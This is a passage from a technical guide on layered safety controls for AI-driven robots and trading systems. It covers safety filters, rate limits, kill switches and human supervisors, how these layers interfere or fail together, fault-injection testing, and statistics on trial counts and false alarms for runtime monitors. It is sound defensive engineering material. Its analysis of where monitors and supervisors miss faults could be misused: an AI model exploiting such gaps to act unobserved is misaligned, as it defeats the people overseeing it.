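If the file does move, the user can fully reverse the action until the upload begins. After that, the user can only compensate, by deleting the shared file and asking colleagues to delete any copies. These steps can't undo the disclosure to a colleague who has already read the salaries. If the agent was working in a disconnected copy of the desktop, the user can reject the move during the review, before anyone else has received the file. Restoring a snapshot of a connected machine would put the file back on the desktop but wouldn't remove the copies from colleagues' computers.

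## Choosing, combining and testing the controls

Holding the mouse release protected the salary file, but slowing the pointer did not, because the user was looking away. A designer can often predict which control will work by asking four questions about each hazard.

### Four questions for each hazard

1. *How fast does the harm arrive?* If the hazard passes the time test, a person can be the main safeguard. If it fails, something automatic has to act first. The two can share the work. Where an operator has time for only some of the necessary actions, Bainbridge wanted the machine to do the rest.
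2. *Can the system measure what makes the situation dangerous?* A distance, a tilt or a price can go into an envelope. "The wrong medicine bottle" can't.
3. *Does the harm build up?* If it does, a rate limit or exposure cap can keep the total tolerable, even when nobody foresaw the cause.
4. *Is there a safe state, and can the system reach it from wherever the fault leaves it?* If not, the system needs a fallback controller that keeps running, and the fault must not disable that controller too.

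The answers point to one or more of the three kinds of control:

| | Envelope | Rate limit or exposure cap | Escape hatch used by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds, on every command | Immediate once the system reaches the limit | Seconds, sometimes many |
| Harms covered | Anything with a measurable boundary, such as distance, force or price | Floods of actions and growing totals, whatever the cause | Anything a person recognises in time, including a wrong task |
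| Harms missed | Wrong objects, wrong goals and anything the sensors miss | A single disastrous action, or harm below the limit | Fast, subtle or unwatched faults |
| Cost of a false alarm | A detour or an unfinished task | A delay, or a rejected action | From a short pause to a dropped pan |
| Dependence on human attention | None from moment to moment, but someone must set and revise it | Low for a cap. A rate limit only buys time, which someone has to use | Total |

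The envelope's failure to catch wrong goals also appears in automated driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mostly check for collisions and feasible manoeuvres, and don't check whether a command still lets the car complete its journey.

FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures-industry trade body, treats checks before each order as the main protection and a kill switch as a last resort. It says the switch may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate checks. But keeping the switch still makes sense, because a firm can easily think its checks are adequate when they aren't, as Knight Capital did.

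For some hazards, the answers to the first three questions are all bad, and none of the three controls helps much. For example, if a robot pours boiling water into a thin glass jar, the jar may crack at once, and nothing the robot measures would have predicted it. The designer has to change the job, by letting the water cool first or by making the robot wait for approval before it pours.

### A kitchen robot with a pan of hot water

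Suppose a household robot carries a pan of hot water at 0.25 m/s, and its supervisor has a 99th-percentile latency of 8 seconds. Before a stop by that supervisor takes effect, the robot travels

$$0.25 \times 8 = 2 \text{ m}.$$

If it then brakes at 0.5 m/s², gently enough to keep the water in the pan, it needs another 6 centimetres to stop. Two metres is most of the way across many kitchens, so the supervisor can't be the safeguard against collisions.

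A safety filter that reacts in 0.1 seconds can stop the robot within 9 centimetres, which is enough to avoid hitting a table. People need more room, because someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 96 centimetres in the 0.6 seconds it takes to react and stop. The filter has to start braking when that person is about 1.05 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error. Someone who comes round a door closer than that could reach the pan before the robot stops. Slowing the robot to 0.1 m/s reduces the distance to about half a metre, so it should slow down near doorways.

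The supervisor has much longer to react when the robot is doing the wrong task. Suppose the supervisor told the robot to empty the pan into the sink, but it takes the pan to the fish tank instead. At 15 seconds it turns away from the sink, at 30 it puts the pan down beside the tank, at 45 it lifts the lid, and at 60 it pours. The filter never intervenes, because the robot keeps a safe distance from everything and everyone throughout. The supervisor has 45 seconds to stop the robot, from when it turns away from the sink to when it pours.

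The 8-second figure might not apply to that sign, since a person who sees the robot turn away may assume it is going round a chair. But even someone who suspects nothing until the lid comes up has 15 seconds left. A pause is the right control here because it does little harm if the robot was going round a chair.

| Hazard | Time to intervene | Measurable? | Builds up? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
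| Pan hits a person | Half a second, if they appear a metre away | Yes, as distance | No | Safety filter |
| Hard braking spills the water | A fraction of a second | Yes, as acceleration and tilt | No | Limit on acceleration |
| Drips make the floor slippery | Minutes | Yes, by weighing the pan | Yes | Cap on water lost before someone checks the floor |
| Water goes into the fish tank | 45 seconds | No | No | Supervisor with a pause button |
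| Water cracks a glass jar | Almost none | No | No | Cooler water, or approval before pouring |

This robot is fairly safe when it stands still and holds the pan level, but a child can still run into it. A locking lid would reduce the harm from several of these hazards and needs no software.

### How the layers interfere

Controls can interfere with each other. A filter that corrects the AI's mistakes also hides them, so the supervisor needs an alert when the share of corrected commands rises, say from 1% to 5%. Without the alert, the supervisor would notice a fault such as a camera that has slipped on its mount only where the filter can't correct for it, such as beside a glass door.

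A limit on acceleration can weaken a filter that comes before it. If the designer limits acceleration and braking to 0.1 m/s² to protect the water, and applies that limit after the filter, stopping takes 2.5 seconds and covers 31 centimetres instead of 6. The designer has to either apply the limit before the filter or base the filter's calculation on the weaker braking.

Rate limits can delay a cancellation in the same way. Suppose the order router has 60 open orders and an empty token bucket that refills at 5 tokens a second. If each cancellation needs a token, a supervisor waits 12 seconds for the last one. FIA says that a limit on messages should never cause an exchange to reject a cancellation. Coinbase's *Exchange FIX Best Practices*, however, says that a batch of up to 15 orders or cancellations counts as one message towards the exchange's rate limit, which implies that single cancellations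 count as well. In batches of 15, the router's 60 cancellations would need only four tokens and take 0.8 seconds.

A stop can disable the fallback controller. If the robot's emergency stop cuts power to the controller that keeps the pan level, pressing it spills the water. The same can happen in trading. Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* describes a kill switch that cancels a firm's open orders and rejects new ones until whoever activated it, or the exchange's trading desk, resets it. That switch would also block a fallback program that sells off the firm's unwanted positions. FIA notes that a kill switch can instead let through orders that reduce risk.

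Even an automatic cancellation can leave a firm worse off. Many exchanges cancel a trader's open orders when the connection fails, but FIA wants this to be optional because cancelling orders can add to risk. For example, a firm might own 10,000 shares and have an open order to sell them. If the connection drops and the exchange cancels the order, the firm still holds shares it wanted to sell.

Layers that rely on the same evidence can also fail together, as the F-16 pilot and Auto GCAS did in South Korea. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a filter that shares the planner's corrupted camera stream. In the kitchen, steam from the pan could corrupt a shared camera's images. Suppose the model and the filter each miss a person in 1% of encounters. If their misses were independent, both would miss in 1 encounter out of 10,000. If steam on a shared camera caused half of each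 one's misses, both would miss in about 1 out of 200, which is 50 times as often. A distance sensor that still works through steam would help more than a second filter on the same camera.

The monitor Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines two kinds of evidence. One part checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Together they detected over 97% of failures that nobody had described to the monitor in advance.

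### Injecting faults

Testers have to cause faults on purpose to find out whether the controls work. For the kitchen robot, they could fog the camera, shift the table's reported position by 10 centimetres, delay commands by half a second, cut the network link, or change "sink" to "tank" in the instruction. They should test each layer with the others off, and then all the layers together, because the conflicts described above appear only when layers run together. They should also press the stop button while the filter is making a correction. They can use a dummy in place of the person and cold coloured water in place of hot water, so that spills are harmless and easy to see.

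In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with two robot models in simulation. Their eight kinds of fault included shifted objects, swapped instructions, delayed commands and a gripper that let go too early. For each run, they checked separately whether the fault took effect, whether the robot then met the danger the fault was meant to create, and whether the robot broke a safety rule.

Skipping the second check can make a robot look safer than it is. In 1,600 runs, every fault took effect, and the robot broke a safety rule in 699, or 44%. But in 370 runs, the robot failed the task in some ordinary way without meeting the danger. Among the 1,230 runs in which it did meet the danger, it broke a rule in 57%. Similarly, a tester who freezes the kitchen robot's camera while the robot is standing still would learn little from the absence of a collision.

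Tian and colleagues also did 1,600 control runs with a fault that changed nothing, and their checks reported no violations. Runs like these show whether the test raises false alarms.

Completing the task is a poor guide to safety. In a later experiment, robots finished the task but broke a safety rule in 281 of 1,661 valid runs with faults, about one in six. In one of these runs, a robot with a swapped instruction released a container more than the permitted distance from its plate, then completed the original task. This matters little when the container is empty, but doing the same with a pan of hot water could scald someone.

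*Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting latency, false alarms, safety margins, task success and recovery success. For a layered system, testers should also record which layer acted first, how often the filter had changed commands before that, and how much time was left when someone or something intervened.

Simulation can directly measure the time available to intervene. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps, then restarted it many times from each saved point to find the last one from which it could still succeed. One model failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs had a saved point from which the robot would succeed at least half the time by simply carrying on. The number rose to 34 with a short scripted recovery, in which the robot froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and backed away.

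The time available therefore depends on the intervention as well as the fault. Recovery didn't always help, and with a deliberately weakened version of the same model, it reduced the number of failures the robot could still rescue. A designer needs to measure the time available for the intervention the supervisor will actually have.

### Testing supervisors who don't expect a fault

Surprise affects even professionals. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes a study in which Casner and colleagues put 18 pilots through three emergencies in a simulator. When an emergency came as a surprise, the pilots responded more slowly and followed the procedure less accurately.

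The driving experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) are closer to the supervisor's job. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes, then had to avoid an object that the car would otherwise hit. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object, although they had received instructions and reminders to pay attention. A camera that checks where supervisors are looking would not have flagged any of these drivers. They made up 28% of the sample, and given its size, the true share is probably between 19% and 39%.

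*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a further analysis of 54 of the drivers, linked three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive to crashing at the end. Testers should record the whole session, because signs that a person will respond late may appear well before the fault.

Testing surprise takes many participants because each person provides only one good measurement. After the first fault, they expect another. A 2026 experiment, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, used rare and unfamiliar events, and included extra surprising scenarios because the researchers expected it to be hard to surprise enough pilots.

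Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, took many measurements from each driver instead. At some point in every 15-second trial, a simulated car began to drift off course without an alert. To stop drivers from learning the faults, the researchers mixed six repetitions of four standard drifts with 24 others that differed in severity and timing. They recorded how long the car had left before it would cross the edge of the road. This is more useful than reaction time alone because a two-second response that is fine for a slow drift would be disastrous for a fast one.

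That method gives good data on how severity affects response, but the drivers were expecting trouble every few seconds, so it can't show what happens in the second hour of a quiet shift. A designer could use it to compare the effects of different faults, then give each real supervisor a single unannounced fault during normal work. The supervisors can agree beforehand to a test sometime in the next three months without knowing the day.

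### How many trials are enough

If a control fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 30 trials the bound is 9.5%, and with none in 3,000 it is 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% would take about 475 trials in total, with no further failures.

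The same calculation applies to the supervisor. To claim that 99% of supervisors respond within 8 seconds, a designer needs about 300 responses from supervisors who had no warning, all under 8 seconds. A company with 30 supervisors can't support a claim close to 99%. It should assume that up to one in ten will miss the fault, and rely on them only for hazards where that miss rate is tolerable.

The trials must also be independent, and repeats of the same scene often aren't. Tian and colleagues chose eight runs and repeated each ten times with a different random seed for the robot model. All 80 repeats reproduced the original behaviour. If a tester runs 30 scenes ten times each and the repeats always agree, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had a similar problem, because their hundreds of test tasks were variations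 on only ten. When they allowed for this, the upper end of their estimate for one monitor's cost doubled. Testers should spend their effort on new kitchens, new obstacles and new people.

A 1% bound may still be far too weak. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a robot that carries hot water twice a day, and someone steps into its path on one trip in 20. That makes 365,000 encounters a year. A filter that failed in 1% of them would fail 3,650 times. To show that it would fail at most once a year, testers would need about 1.1 million independent trials with no failures. A simulator might run that many, but the result would be only as good as the simulation. At that scale, the lid on the pan is a better use of effort than more trials.

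### How many false alarms are tolerable

A monitor that checks 30 times a second makes 108,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor wrongly stops the system about once an hour, which would soon tempt people to switch the monitor off. The chance per check would have to be about 1 in 26 million to get one false stop in 240 hours, which is a month of eight-hour days.

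Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a warning sign to last for some time before the system acts on it. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks which objects a robot model gives most weight to, compares this with a successful run, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. In tests on four models in a simulated kitchen, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failing runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones.

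The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into runs of up to 20 seconds. That could be early enough to interrupt a wrong task, but it is too late to prevent a collision, because the kitchen robot would travel 75 centimetres during the three-second wait alone. At a false-stop rate of 3% to 5%, a robot that did 20-second tasks one after another would make five to nine false stops an hour. It helps to convert every published rate into stops per hour before comparing it.

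Whether a false stop is worth tolerating depends on what the true stops save. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate at which a monitor costs as much as it saves:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{K}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, $S$ the average saving from stopping such a run early, and $K$ the cost of stopping a good run and starting again. They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as one reset.

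In one test, 13.7% of runs failed and a simple monitor raised an alarm in 87.9% of those. Each of these alarms saved 0.09 resets, while a needless stop cost 1.24. The break-even rate was therefore

$$0.159 \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 1\%.$$

The researchers had tuned the monitor to stop 5% of good runs. On new runs, it stopped 7.25% of the good ones, so the operator would have done better without it. Another monitor with the same 5% target stopped 26.5%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using only if it stopped no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs.

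Safety monitors may still be worth the money when failures do damage. Every failure in the experiments was a robot running out of time, so an early stop saved a few seconds and prevented no damage. If each failure also did damage worth one reset, and the alarm came soon enough to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise to about 11% and the same monitor would be worth having. To prevent a scald, the operator should accept many more false stops, provided that they don't lead people to switch the monitor off.

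### Setting the pass criteria

The designer should write down the pass criteria before testing starts, because it is easy to explain away a failure afterwards. They should cover useful work as well as safety, or a robot that refuses to move will pass. For the kitchen robot, they might look like this:

| Test | The robot passes if | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different simulated scenes with a person in the way | It never touches the person | Contact in at most 0.1% of such scenes |
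| 300 different real scenes with a dummy | It never touches the dummy | Contact in at most 1% |
| 300 unwarned supervisors, one wrong task each | All of them pause it before it pours | At most 1% miss the error |
| Stop button pressed in 60 different situations | The pan stays level every time | A spill in at most 5% |
| 240 hours of normal work | It makes no false stops and finishes 95% of tasks | At most one false stop in 80 hours |

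The confidence in the last row applies only to the false stops. The task target is included because of results such as one where a filter prevented every collision but the robot finished only one run in 20.

These percentages apply only to conditions like those in the tests. If all 300 real scenes had good lighting, the result is weak evidence of how the robot would behave in a kitchen at dusk. Testers should also report any fault that didn't take effect, or any scene in which the robot never came near the dummy, and replace those trials instead of counting them as passes.

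After fixing a fault that made the robot fail a test, the team has to restart the count and repeat all 300 scenes, because the fix may have changed how the robot behaves in the other 299. The same applies when the developer updates the model. If a product gets a new model every month, it is practical to repeat the simulated tests each time, but not the tests with unwarned supervisors. A designer who can't repeat those tests should give the supervisor only a small share of the job.
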